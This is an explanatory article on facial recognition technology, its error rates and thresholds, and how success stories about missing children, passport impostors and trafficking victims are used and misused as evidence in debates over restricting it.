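# Missing children, false documents and trafficking cases as evidence in the debate over facial recognition

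## The technology and the argument from beneficial uses

Facial recognition software turns face images into numbers and scores how similar two faces are. Police forces use it to search photo databases, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, and some forces use it to scan crowds for wanted people. Research began in the 1960s, and accuracy rose sharply after 2014, when developers adopted deep neural networks (layered programs that learn patterns from many examples). Some US states and cities have since banned or restricted its use, especially by police. People who oppose such limits often cite the same few successes: missing children found, impostors caught at airports with other people's passports, and trafficking victims identified from online advertisements. These uses rely on different kinds of comparison, so how much the successes count against restriction depends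 partly on how the software works.

### From a face to a score

The US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A feature extractor, nowadays a neural network, passes the pixels through many layers of weighted sums to produce a list of numbers called a template. A comparator measures how far apart two templates are, for instance by treating them as arrows in a space of many dimensions and taking the angle between them, and gives closer templates a higher similarity score.

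Developers train the extractor on labelled photos of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They aim for photos of the same person to produce nearby templates, even when the lighting, pose and expression differ, and for photos of different people to produce distant ones.

Each developer picks its own scale for similarity scores, and the National Academies list one that runs from 0 to 1 and another that runs from 0 to 19,000. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance that two photos show the same person, and a strong score from one product may be a weak one from another. Tripathi and Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, report in *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* that the force counts any match above 80% similarity as positive and has given no reason for that figure. Photos of two different people will usually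 produce a low score, but so will two photos of the same person if one is badly out of focus.

### Thresholds and the two errors

The threshold is the similarity score above which the software reports a match. The system's owner chooses it, often on the vendor's advice, and no value is right for every purpose. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) defines two error rates that depend on this choice. It is a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, which tests facial recognition software.

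- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as a match.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that the software wrongly rejects.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so an accuracy figure means little unless it comes with both rates at the same threshold.

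An accuracy rate means little without a description of the photos. The leading programs of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots, but those were standardised pictures of people facing the camera. When NIST searched the same number of mugshots with one heavily blurred photo, nearly every program failed. One ranked the right person 16th and another 42nd. The National Academies treat this result as a sign of both the technology's power and its limit.

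### One comparison, a million comparisons, a crowd

A one-to-one check compares a person's face with a single photo, such as the one in their passport. A one-to-many search compares one face with every photo in a database to find possible identities. When police take that face from an existing photo or recording, the search is retrospective facial recognition. Live facial recognition scans passers-by in real time against a watchlist, the set of people the operators want to find. The scoring is much the same in each case. What changes is the number of comparisons, and with it the room for error:

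Expected false matches = number of comparisons × false match rate

Suppose the threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the strict end of the range that Grother and colleagues call typical for one-to-one access control. The table compares this rate with one a thousand times lower.

| Use | Comparisons | Expected false matches at 1 in 100,000 | Expected false matches at 1 in 100 million |
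|---|---|---|---|
| One traveller with another person's passport | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| One face against 1 million photos | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

So a setting that lets through one borrowed passport in 100,000 also returns about ten wrong people for each search of a million photos. Operators of large databases who rely on a threshold need a much stricter one, which misses more true matches. Grother and colleagues reverse the formula to find it. If an operator will accept a false match in one search out of 100 on a database of a million, the required false match rate is 0.01 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million.

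The formula is only a first approximation, because it treats all pairs of strangers as equally easy to confuse. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and are higher in women than in men and higher in children and the elderly than in the middle-aged. Identical twins match at almost any threshold. A few search programs, however, keep their false alarm rate roughly steady as the database grows.

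Live facial recognition needs a strict match threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a six-hour deployment in Ilford, east London, on 6 January 2026, with a watchlist of 16,843 people and an estimated 18,285 faces scanned. That makes roughly 308 million comparisons, so a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would have produced about 3,000 false alerts. The force recorded 12 alerts, none of them false, and seven arrests. The threshold it used, 0.64 on that product's scale, must therefore correspond to a far lower false match rate.

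According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces scanned. This figure should not be compared directly with a rate per comparison, which would be far lower, or a rate per alert, which would be far higher. The deployment record has columns for true and false alerts but none for misses, meaning wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, and it is hard to see how the force could count them.

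Detectives often search without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and a human reviewer looks for a likely match. If the person sought is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, so the outcome depends on the reviewer as much as on the software. Investigators accept this because a weak lead may be the only one they have. These searches are also far more routine than the famous cases suggest. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) puts retrospective searches of Britain's Police National Database at over 25,000 a month.

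### How the flagship uses differ

The search for a missing child is a one-to-many search that starts from whatever photo the family has, which may be years old. Children's faces change faster than adults', so two photos of the same child may well score too low to count as a match. Police can lower the threshold to catch such pairs, but this also produces more false matches. A match is only a lead, and a recovery requires someone to physically locate the child and confirm the child's identity. This distinction matters for totals such as the 2,930 children whom Delhi police "matched" in four days, according to the World Economic Forum's *India is using facial-recognition to reunite missing children with their families*.

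A passport check is usually one-to-one, with a cooperative subject and a good reference photo. Officers catch an impostor when the faces fail to match, meaning the similarity score falls below the threshold. A false match lets the impostor through, while a false non-match delays an honest traveller, who can often try again. The check works against borrowed documents, but a forged passport with the bearer's own photograph would pass a face comparison. Some border systems are one-to-many. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) puts the Traveler Verification Service at US airports in this category because it compares a live photo with a stored set of images.

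Trafficking and child abuse investigations also need one-to-many searches, but with photos that nobody took for identification. An investigator may start with a face in an advertisement or an abuse image and search police photos or pictures scraped from the web. The search can also run the other way, from a missing child's photo to a collection of advertisements. Clearview AI claims to hold 30 billion scraped images, according to the National Academies. Even with a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, searching them all would yield about 300 false matches. A false match may put a stranger's name into an abuse inquiry or lead officers to look for the wrong victim.

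Facial recognition's good record at passport gates is weak evidence of how well it works in searches of scraped photos, and results from either use are weak evidence of how well it works on crowds. Patrick Grother made a similar point about demographic differences when NIST released its 2019 study, saying that any discussion of them is incomplete unless it separates the tasks.

### The argument in steps

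The argument from beneficial uses usually runs as follows.

1. Facial recognition solved these cases. It found the child, exposed the impostor or identified the victim.
2. The cases matter greatly.
3. Restrictions would take the tool away from investigators and border officers, so future victims would pay for them.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step. The first includes a claim about what would have happened in the same cases without the technology. *Face Facts* (2020), a two-page flyer from the US trade body the Security Industry Association, argues that detectives would otherwise have to sift through thousands of images by hand, which is slower and more prone to error. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, likewise credits live scanning with more arrests than police could otherwise make. Both claims are plausible, but neither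 comes with a comparison of similar cases handled with and without the software.

The third step depends on what the restriction covers. The weak conclusion, that the law should permit these particular uses, is easily confused with the strong one, that it should permit the technology broadly. Someone could accept all three steps and still want a ban with exceptions for passport gates and searches for missing children.

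The flyer shows how the two get mixed. It sets a trafficking rescue and a 2018 impostor case at Dulles airport, near Washington, beside a subway bomb scare and a newspaper shooting, and uses them all against a "blanket ban", on the ground that such a ban excludes every present and future use whatever its purpose. That is a fair objection to a blanket ban. It gives no help in choosing between narrow exceptions and general permission. (The association also wrote that thousands of investigations had not led to a single false arrest. That has not held up: Tripathi and Jain later counted three wrongful arrests in the United States.)

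A British example is *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics*, a government announcement of December 2025. It lists vulnerable missing people among those whom police use the technology to locate, but gives no figure for how many have been found. The results it does report are 1,300 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in two years and more than 100 registered sex offenders found in breach of their conditions. Arrests may be a good reason to allow police use, but that reason is separate from finding missing people.

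Defenders of the strong conclusion reply that the same program and database can serve both murder and missing-child inquiries, and that legislators cannot list every worthwhile use in advance. Critics answer that if one system does both jobs, approving it for the sympathetic use also makes the other possible. This risk is known as function creep, the use of a system beyond the purpose for which it was approved. Tripathi and Jain see an instance in Delhi, where police obtained the software to trace missing children and later used it in criminal investigations. If they are right that this is a general risk, even the weak conclusion is less modest than it looks. Much of the dispute is about whether the law can keep the uses apart once a police force owns the system.

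### Advocates and critics

A joint report by the US Department of Homeland Security, Department of Justice and White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2024) begins its list of benefits with missing children and human trafficking. Border agencies, police forces and vendors make much the same argument, as do child protection groups such as Thorn, a US non-profit that builds software for finding sexually exploited children.

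Supporters differ in how strongly they endorse the technology. The trade body techUK backs police use but asks for clear and consistent regulation. Susannah Drury of the British charity Missing People said that the technology could help to find more missing people, but that its ethical implications and the necessary safeguards needed to be better understood first. Her position is close to a conditional version of the weak conclusion.

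Civil liberties groups lead the opposition. Jasleen Chaggar of the British campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) called live facial recognition "a mass surveillance tool". Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, calls in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* for at least a halt to the Home Office's rollout. Both objections would hold even if the software made no mistakes, and Tripathi and Jain say that an accurate system could do irreversible harm by making constant surveillance possible.

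Some academics want an outright ban, while others focus on unequal error rates. Tripathi and Jain, like many others, cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as evidence that facial recognition errs more often on women of colour, but that study tested programs that guess a person's sex from one image, which is a different task. NIST's tests are better evidence of unequal false match rates. Sex workers' organisations object more narrowly that searching advertisements for trafficking victims also lets the police identify consenting adults.

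The British government has recently decided to allow police to use facial recognition broadly, with conditions. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, ministers promised a law requiring police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules.

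## What a success story can and cannot show

A true success story shows that a use is possible. If a police officer in California searched online sex advertisements for a missing girl's face and found her, facial recognition can help to find a missing girl. That is worth knowing about a new technology, but advocates usually draw a larger conclusion. An article in Government Technology against proposed bans argued that facial recognition "has already proven its value on many occasions", citing missing children who were found as an example. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that promotes technological innovation, called the benefits of police use "well-proven" in a statement against bans (ITIF, 2020). The tool's value depends on how often it works, how much it adds and what it costs, and a true story may include none of this information.

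### Four missing quantities

Anyone who wants to get from "it worked here" to "it is worth having" needs four further quantities.

- The denominator is the number of all searches that police ran, including those that found nobody.
- The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same cases without the technology.
- The errors are the wrong people to whom searches led the police, and the right people whom searches missed.
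- The cost to people scanned is what the system takes, mainly in privacy, from everyone else whose face it compares.

Even a successful search usually returns wrong matches. The Security Industry Association's *Facial Recognition Success Stories Showcase Positive Use Cases of the Technology* (2020), a list of more than 30 cases, includes the case of a man who left rice cookers in a New York subway station and caused a bomb scare. The software returned several hundred possible matches, and detectives needed an hour to settle on the right one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants a moratorium on federal use, reports in its *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) that the Michigan State Police set their software to return 243 candidates per search, however low their scores. Most wrong candidates come to no harm because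 a reviewer discards them, so the important number is how many people the police wrongly approached, investigated or arrested.

Some results can be hard to classify as successes or errors. In one northern Virginia case on the industry list, a search led detectives to a man who had been in jail elsewhere when the assault took place. The association counts this as a success because police cleared him quickly, but it was also a false lead, whether the software or the witness who supplied the photo was at fault.

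The harm to people scanned is the hardest of the four to measure. The Michigan database held 55 million images in 2023, according to the ACLU, and a search can involve any of them. A single search does almost no harm to any one of these people. The objection is to keeping such a system in place, because it can discourage people from speaking or assembling freely. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, also points to the opportunity cost, since a city could spend the money on something more useful.

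### A hundred recoveries, five of them added

The benefit of a tool is the difference that it makes:

Added recoveries = cases × (recovery rate with the tool − recovery rate without it)

An announced total, such as the 34 children and teenagers in Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026), corresponds at most to the number of cases in which police had the tool available, whether or not it helped, multiplied by the recovery rate in those cases. The total doesn't show what the recovery rate would have been without the tool.

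In this invented example, a police force uses facial recognition software in 125 missing-child cases, recovers 100 of the children (80%) and announces 100 recoveries. Without the software, detectives would still have recovered 95 (76%) by phoning friends, checking bus stations and waiting for some of the children to come home. The software therefore added 125 × (0.80 − 0.76) = 5 recoveries. The table keeps the announced figure fixed and changes only the recovery rate without the software.

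| Recovery rate without the tool (invented) | Recoveries without the tool | Announced recoveries | Added recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 76% | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| 84% | 105 | 100 | −5 |

All 100 announced recoveries are real in every row. The outcome in the last row is possible if detectives spend so long on false leads that they neglect better ones.

The rates in the formula should refer to recovery within a set time, such as three days or a week, or the study should measure how long children stay missing. A year-end total counts a child the same whether police find them on the second day or the twentieth, but those 18 days may matter more than anything else in the case. Advocates who stress speed have a good point here.

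Researchers have examined this problem with AMBER Alerts, the appeals that US police broadcast after some child abductions. The US Department of Justice said in 2021 that 1,064 children had been rescued specifically because of the alerts. Griffin (2010), in *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes*, studied 333 publicised successes and found that most involved relatively benign abductors and few involved a clear threat to life. Griffin, Williams and Kadleck (2022), in *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, studied 472 alerts from 2012 to 2015. Among children who came back safely, they compared those whom the alert had helped to find with those in whose recovery it had played no role. The two groups were alike on the factors that the researchers could measure, which suggests that neither had been in much danger. The abductor's relationship to the child did predict the outcome. Griffin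 is quoted in *Texas Amber Alert effectiveness questioned amid surge in issuance* (Jones, 2024) as saying that where an alert worked, "probably normal law enforcement would have worked".

These studies relied on media accounts, so cases that seem alike may differ in unreported ways. A public appeal also differs from a face search. Still, the studies show that there can be serious doubt about whether a programme prevents much harm even when it has recorded at least 1,000 rescues.

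### How a case becomes a story

Selection bias is distortion that occurs when reported cases differ systematically from the full set of cases. It can arise at several points between a child's disappearance and a legislative hearing.

Police choose which cases get a search. They need a usable photo, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) notes that the vast majority of crimes reported in Scotland come without one. In most areas a supervisor must also approve a search of the Police National Database, and nobody records the refusals. The software will do better than it would across all cases if detectives search only with sharp, recent photos, and worse if they save it for cases in which everything else has failed.

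Many searches leave no record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to count searches made on commercial and non-profit services between October 2019 and March 2022. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reports about 63,000 and calls this an undercount. Neither the FBI nor the vendor, Marinus Analytics, had counted searches on Traffic Jam, a service for trafficking investigations. US Customs and Border Protection had no counts at all. Thorn's service, Spotlight, kept only the latest search for each photo, so nine failed searches for a photo followed by a successful one would count as a single successful search. FEDweek reports that officials at another agency first said employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches.

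Press offices choose which results to publicise. In *Six Questions to Ask Before Accepting a Surveillance Technology*, Stanley (2022) complains that police can put successes on television "while burying their failures". Stanley's example is a robber, possibly the first criminal caught by facial recognition, whose sentencing the Chicago police announced in 2014. Stanley expects that the public will never find out how many false leads officers had chased before that, in the robber's case and in others.

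Lobbyists and witnesses choose which stories to repeat. *Wired* reported the California girl's case, which dates from April 2019, and the Security Industry Association used it in its flyer of February 2020 and again in its longer list. According to the flyer, the officer "used facial recognition", but according to the list the officer used Spotlight, which has facial recognition among its features, so it is unclear how much the face search contributed. A Maryland firearms case seems to appear twice in the list, under different headings and in nearly the same words. A coalition letter to Congress, published by ITIF (2019), cited missing children and sex trafficking in general terms, and Castro (2020), in *Testimony of Daniel Castro*, mentioned trafficking victims again to a House committee. A legislator who meets the claim in a flyer, a letter and a hearing may take it for three pieces of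 evidence, though all three could rest on the same few cases.

### Ten stories from a weak tool and a strong one

A search counts as a success here if it finds the right person. A tool with a 1% success rate needs about 1,000 searches to produce ten successes, while one with a 50% success rate needs about 20. If nobody reports the number of searches, the two records look the same.

If police choose which successes to publicise, a weak tool and a strong one can produce the same number of published stories, even when both run the same number of searches. Suppose two forces run 2,000 searches each. The weak tool produces about 20 successes on average and the strong one about 1,000, and each press office releases its ten best. The weak tool has a more than 99% chance of producing at least ten successes, so ten stories were almost certain to appear in either case and are almost no evidence of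 which tool a force has.

In Scotland, success stories can be compared with the total number of searches. Police Scotland ran 4,006 retrospective searches in 2023–24, and the commissioner found evidence of 81 matches or leads, about 2%. The review also contains five case studies, including a sexual assault on a tourist in which the suspect's profile picture matched a custody photo taken 27 years earlier. These cases cannot be used to estimate how often searches produce a match or lead, because the review set out to gather examples "pointing to the value" of the searches. One of the five also predates Police Scotland's use of the tool in question, so its search is not among the 4,006.

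The 2% figure also needs careful interpretation because it counts leads rather than solved cases, and poor custody photos, which the commissioner named as a problem in Scotland, lower it. A low rate does not make a search worthless. Don Erickson, chief executive of the Security Industry Association, and Dan Merkle, who chairs its advisory board on artificial intelligence, write in *Facial recognition is solving crimes* that most queries generate no lead, and argue that such queries are not failures of the technology. They are right that a search that produces no lead may do no harm, but it should still be counted when calculating the rate.

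### The advocates' replies

Critics also select their stories, as Stanley concedes. Erickson and Merkle count seven reported cases in six years in which facial recognition allegedly led to a wrongful arrest, against thousands of investigations. They attribute each to people failing to establish probable cause. They also hold that the published successes are "just the tip of the iceberg". The count of wrongful arrests has since grown to at least nine documented in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes arrests in which officers treated a candidate from the software as probable cause.

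The reply is correct about rates. Nine wrongful arrests over an unknown number of searches give no error rate, and they cannot show that the technology does more harm than good. The counts of successes and wrongful arrests are also both minimums, so the ratio between them is meaningless. Police may keep a success quiet to protect a victim or an open investigation. They also decide whether to disclose that a search led to an arrest. The ACLU says that police and prosecutors have regularly withheld this from courts and defendants, so a wrongly arrested person may never learn that software played a part. The wrongful arrests do prove that the safeguard advocates rely on, a human check before anyone acts, sometimes fails, which refutes ITIF's 2020 claim that most of the concerns "remain hypothetical".

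Castro makes a related complaint about critics' evidence. The ACLU compared photos of members of Congress with mugshots, using Amazon's software at a confidence threshold of 80%, and reported false matches. Amazon recommends 99% for police work, and one of its executives said that this threshold would have cut the error rate from 5% to zero. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the industry's list of cases, none of which comes with a threshold or a count of failed searches.

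Another reply is that one rescued child justifies many quick searches. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one search in 1,000 adds a recovery and that each search takes an analyst ten minutes. That is about 170 hours of work per additional recovery, which few people would call too much. Suppose also that one search in 100 sends detectives after the wrong person for four hours. This adds 40 hours and ten unwelcome visits to strangers, and many people would still accept that. A tool with a very low success rate can therefore be worth using, and critics who treat such a rate as decisive are mistaken.

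The argument is limited, though, because the ten minutes cover only the search and not the work of building the database. It therefore supports searching custody photos that the police already hold much better than it supports scraping billions of images from the web, or scanning a crowd in case a missing child walks past. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, by Georgetown University's privacy researchers, draws similar distinctions in its section "A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition", calling some police uses "far less controversial" than others and directly comparable to longstanding practice. The same arithmetic also applies to many purposes besides finding missing children, so anyone who relies on it should state its limits.

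Erickson and Merkle report that many officials regard facial recognition as a "game-changer" and point to crimes they say police would never have solved without it. This testimony is evidence, because a detective knows which leads the team had exhausted, and in some cases the file supports the claim. The industry list includes a man accused of assaulting a ten-year-old girl. The FBI identified him after a 16-year manhunt, when he applied for a passport. After 16 years without an arrest, there is good reason to think that another year without facial recognition would not have produced one. There is no such record for a child who has been missing for two days, so the detective can only guess whether police would have found the child without it.

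Testimony is also a poor source for success and error rates, because people remember successful searches better than unsuccessful ones. The Scottish staff whom the commissioner's team interviewed agreed that the searches were useful, but their force had collected no data on outcomes or errors. They also said that a child abuse case with 10,000 images, which used to take up to three days to review, now took about an hour before the final human check. This claim about time saved would be easy to test by timing the reviews.

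The ethical reply is the hardest to dismiss. After California's senate voted in 2019 to ban facial recognition in police body cameras, ITIF (2019) objected that the ban would undermine the identification of trafficking victims and of lost or abducted children. Much the same objection applies to a randomised trial, which would deny some missing children, chosen by lot, a search that might find them. If police have the tool and believe it works, it is hard to imagine telling a parent that their child is in the control group. Doctors do randomise patients when they are unsure which treatment is better, and the lack of good evidence suggests similar uncertainty here. Still, few police chiefs would agree to such a trial, and they would have some reason to refuse. The objection rules out randomised trials, but not other kinds of study.

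### Studies that deny no child a search

The simplest way to get better evidence is to log every search and every refused request as it happens. The log would record the purpose, the quality of the photo, the database, the threshold, the number of candidates, the reviewer's choice, what officers did next and the outcome after a fixed period, including anyone they wrongly approached. Before each search, detectives could also write down their other leads and how likely they think a recovery is within a week, which would turn their testimony into a forecast that others can score. Marinus Analytics told GAO that it could add search tracking if a client asked for it, so the obstacle is hardly technical, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner has recommended that Police Scotland collect better data on effectiveness. A log would show the total number of searches and many of the errors, but apart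 from the forecasts it would provide little evidence of what would have happened without facial recognition.

A staggered rollout lets researchers estimate how facial recognition affects recovery rates. Police units receive the tool on different dates, in an order drawn by lot, and researchers compare units that have it with units still waiting. This is easier to justify ethically because no force can train everyone at once. Police Scotland had 340 licences for the Police National Database and more than 80 people waiting for training, so drawing lots for the order would not have deprived anyone of access. Existing outcome studies, such as one on racial disparities in arrests that the ACLU cites, had to work with forces that chose whether to adopt the software.

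The comparison must cover all missing-child cases in each unit, not only those with a search, or selection bias will return. Units still waiting for access must not use a neighbouring unit's login. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 76% to 80%, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,700 cases in each group if they assigned cases individually. Assigning whole units requires more, so several forces would have to take part. Trafficking cases are probably too rare for this design unless the effect is large.

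Researchers can test face searches without new cases by blindly re-searching solved ones. They take old files in which the answer is certain, give the original photos to analysts who do not know it, and have them search the database as it stood at the time. They must remove photos that police added later, especially any taken when the case was solved, since these would make success almost automatic. The set should also include people who were never in the database, because those searches show how often analysts pick a stranger. Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement Use* quotes Clare Garvie of Georgetown's privacy center, who complains that police have relied on face searches for more than 20 years without asking how reliable the results are. This design would measure the reliability of the software and the human reviewer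 together, on the poor photos that detectives actually have.

If the files include cases that detectives solved without facial recognition, researchers can also estimate how often a search on the first day would have produced the right name and how many days it might have saved. These estimates will probably overstate the tool's benefit, because solved cases tend to have better photos and more cooperative witnesses than open ones.

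## Case stories from trafficking and child abuse investigations

Trafficking investigators often know which child they are looking for and need to find out where someone is selling her. Investigators of child abuse images can see a child but do not know who it is. Advocates cite successes from both kinds of work, and most of the stories involve the products Spotlight, Traffic Jam or Clearview AI.

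### From a missing child to an advertisement

Thorn built Spotlight for trafficking cases. Julie Cordua, then Thorn's chief executive, explained the tool at an Amazon conference in June 2019, and Quartz reported on her talk.

1. Spotlight collects online sex advertisements. About 150,000 new ones appear in the United States each day, across dozens of websites that sprang up after the authorities closed Backpage, the largest, in 2018.
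2. Amazon's Rekognition software processes the pictures. One function reads phone numbers that appear as images, which an ordinary text search would miss. Another detects faces and compares them with photos of missing children, for instance from the register of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit.
3. An investigator looks at the advertisements that come back and judges whether they show the child.
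4. If they do, an officer answers the advertisement, tries to get an appointment and meets the child in person. Speed matters, because a new advertisement can draw as many as 85 calls in its first hour.

Facial recognition is only part of the second step. A known phone number can lead to the same advertisement, so not every Spotlight success comes from face comparison. Cordua said that hits come quickly when a child is first sold, because she still uses her own number and her Facebook pictures. After three or four months that stops. Some of the missing children had never been photographed, so a face search cannot help them. Thorn has since given up Spotlight. Thorn (2024) announced that the tool would continue elsewhere under Kristin Boorse, who had overseen it for years.

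Traffic Jam does much the same job. The Next Web's *This company is using facial recognition to fight human trafficking* (2018) reports that Emily Kennedy developed it at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Marinus Analytics in 2014 to sell it to police. According to Amazon, Marinus added Rekognition in 2017, so detectives had been searching advertisements with Traffic Jam for some years before it could compare faces. Amazon, which supplies Rekognition, also quotes a former detective as saying that reuniting some children with their families "couldn't be done" without such technology. When Amazon suspended police use of the software in 2020, it continued to supply anti-trafficking groups.

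The number of advertisements makes false matches likely. A month of advertisements contains about 4.5 million faces if each shows one face. If an officer searched them all for one child, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 45 wrong advertisements, while a rate of 1 in 100 million would usually produce none. The errors would also cluster around particular people, because advertisers post repeatedly. Cordua described a search in Northern California that found 600 advertisements for a single missing child, and an adult who resembled a missing child could appear just as often.

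### From an abuse image to a name

*Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation of the federal police, describes how officers use Clearview to try to identify an unknown child. An officer uploads a picture of the child, and the software compares the face with images the company has scraped from the web. It returns the likely matches, each with a link to the page where Clearview found the photo. The officer follows the links to look for a name, a school or a relative, and local police then have to find the child and confirm the identity. The federal police's specialists often searched several images of the same child, taken at different ages or in different light.

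The method works only if someone has posted a photo of the child, or of the adult the child has become, on a page that Clearview copied. The abuse may also have ended long ago, in which case correctly identifying the victim can lead to help for them or provide a witness for a prosecution, without removing anyone from danger.

### A missing-child poster in California

The best-known Spotlight story dates from April 2019. According to a *Wired* article that year, a police officer in California saw a poster of a missing girl on social media and ran the picture through Spotlight. The search returned sex advertisements showing the girl, who had been on sale for weeks, and led to her recovery.

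Her name and face were already on the poster. The software connected her face with the advertisements, which meant the police could reach her. She had been for sale for weeks, which supports the case for the software because it suggests that nobody was about to find the advertisements by other means. It is less clear whether the face comparison or a text search found them.

The industry's retellings don't name the officer, the police department or the girl. This anonymity is proper for a child victim, but it leaves outsiders with no court file to look up. Thorn also withholds details of its methods. Ruben Van der Dussen, who directed its innovation lab, told IEEE Spectrum in *Tech Startup Thorn Takes Aim at Child Sexual Exploitation and Trafficking* that describing the tools in detail could jeopardise investigations. Both are good reasons for secrecy, but they leave the public with little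 evidence beyond the accounts of the people involved.

### Fourteen of 21 victims in Indiana

Hill and Dance's New York Times article *Clearview’s Facial Recognition App Is Identifying Child Victims of Abuse* (2020) made Clearview's use in abuse cases widely known. Its main example came from Indiana, where police had images of 21 victims of the same offender. Clearview helped police identify 14 of them, according to *Victim identification officer says Clearview facial recognition biggest breakthrough*, a summary of the article on the trade site Biometric Update.

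The police had already caught the offender. Charles Cohen, a retired chief of the Indiana State Police, explained that investigators wanted to tell the victims about the arrest and "see if they wanted to make victim statements". Such statements can lengthen a sentence and sometimes lead to restitution. The law firm Eisenberg & Baum's *Start-Up Tech Company Uses Facial Recognition to Find Victims* (2020) repeats this account and adds that the youngest victim was 13. "Identified" here means that the police learned the victims' names and could contact them, and it would be wrong to count these 14 victims as rescues.

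This story is better evidence than most because it includes the seven searches, out of 21, that produced no name. The source is also a police officer rather than the vendor, and contact with the victims would have exposed a wrong name. However, the published accounts do not give the number of victims who confirmed their identity, and one case with a good result does not show how well facial recognition worked in all the cases where police tried it.

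The Times also quoted a Canadian victim identification officer who called Clearview "the biggest breakthrough in the last decade". The officer lacked permission to discuss investigations and spoke anonymously. CameraForensics, which makes tools for the same investigators, had decided against including facial recognition in them, although its founder, Matt Burns, said he understood why investigators would want it.

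### Three stories that New York police disputed

In January 2020, BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview's marketing emails and flyers and asked the New York Police Department about three cases the company had advertised. None involved a child, but they are a fair test of how far to trust the company's accounts.

After the rice cooker scare in New York in August 2019, Clearview told police agencies across the country that its software had linked the suspect's photo to an online profile in less than five seconds. The New York Police Department said that it had not used Clearview and had identified the man by comparing a still from a surveillance video with its own arrest photos. Facial recognition did help to solve the case, but apparently the software was not Clearview's. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, replied that "multiple agencies" had used Clearview to identify the suspect. After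 the state police and the transit authority denied involvement, Ton-That said that a federal agency had used it, but did not name the agency.

Clearview also claimed to have identified a man who assaulted two people outside a Brooklyn bar and another who groped a woman on the subway, both in 2018. The police denied that Clearview had identified either man. Ton-That said the company had run the published photos as a test and sent the results to a tip line without giving its name. That may well be true, but it would mean that Clearview had only sent in leads and then advertised the cases as solved by its software. The man in the Brooklyn case turned himself in. In the subway case, the founder of the Guardian Angels, a volunteer anti-crime group, said that an acquaintance of the suspect provided the tip, which the group delivered by hand.

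A later Clearview email used the Brooklyn assault again and showed a "possible match" from an Argentine LinkedIn page. The man on that page had a different name from the man who had surrendered, so the company seems to have used a false lead to advertise its product.

BuzzFeed could check these stories because they had dates and places and involved a police department with a press office. Many vendor stories lack such details. Flock Safety, a US company, keeps an online archive of success stories, but they mainly concern licence plates, so even if accurate they are poor evidence about facial recognition. Clearview publicises its successes, including its part in rescue operations in New York, and has paid for friendly coverage. Freethink's *Facial recognition ID's missing kids with 99.85% accuracy* carries the label "In partnership with Clearview AI". The 99.85% in the headline cannot be the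 share of missing children found. However many stories a vendor adds, its archive will still have the selection bias described earlier, but it would be more useful if each entry named a police force that outsiders could ask.

### Where Thorn's figures come from

Supporters of Spotlight often repeat that it cuts investigation time by 65%. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition technology accelerates trafficking investigations* traces the figure to a blog post by Amazon's cloud business, which sells Rekognition. Biometric Update reported that Thorn had sped up its own investigations, while Quartz applied the saving to police investigations. The saving was credited to Rekognition together with other Amazon tools, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much came from comparing faces. The figure is also repeated without a baseline, such as the hours a typical case took before.

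Another number changed meaning between sources. AWS, the same Amazon business, wrote of about 150,000 child sex trafficking advertisements a day. In Quartz's report, 150,000 is the number of all new advertisements selling sex in the United States, and the difficulty is working out which few of them show children.

The totals of children identified come from Thorn's users. *The Spotlight Tool; A Force for Change*, a page from Thorn's partner Dressember, cites a user survey in which Spotlight had assisted in over 25,000 cases in 2019. The survey also credited it with helping to identify nearly 5,500 child trafficking victims and nearly 6,500 traffickers. Dressember regards these numbers as the low end because just over 20% of users had reported. They may be, but multiplying them by five would be a mistake, because officers with a success to report are probably more likely to answer a survey,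 and two officers on the same case may both report the same child.

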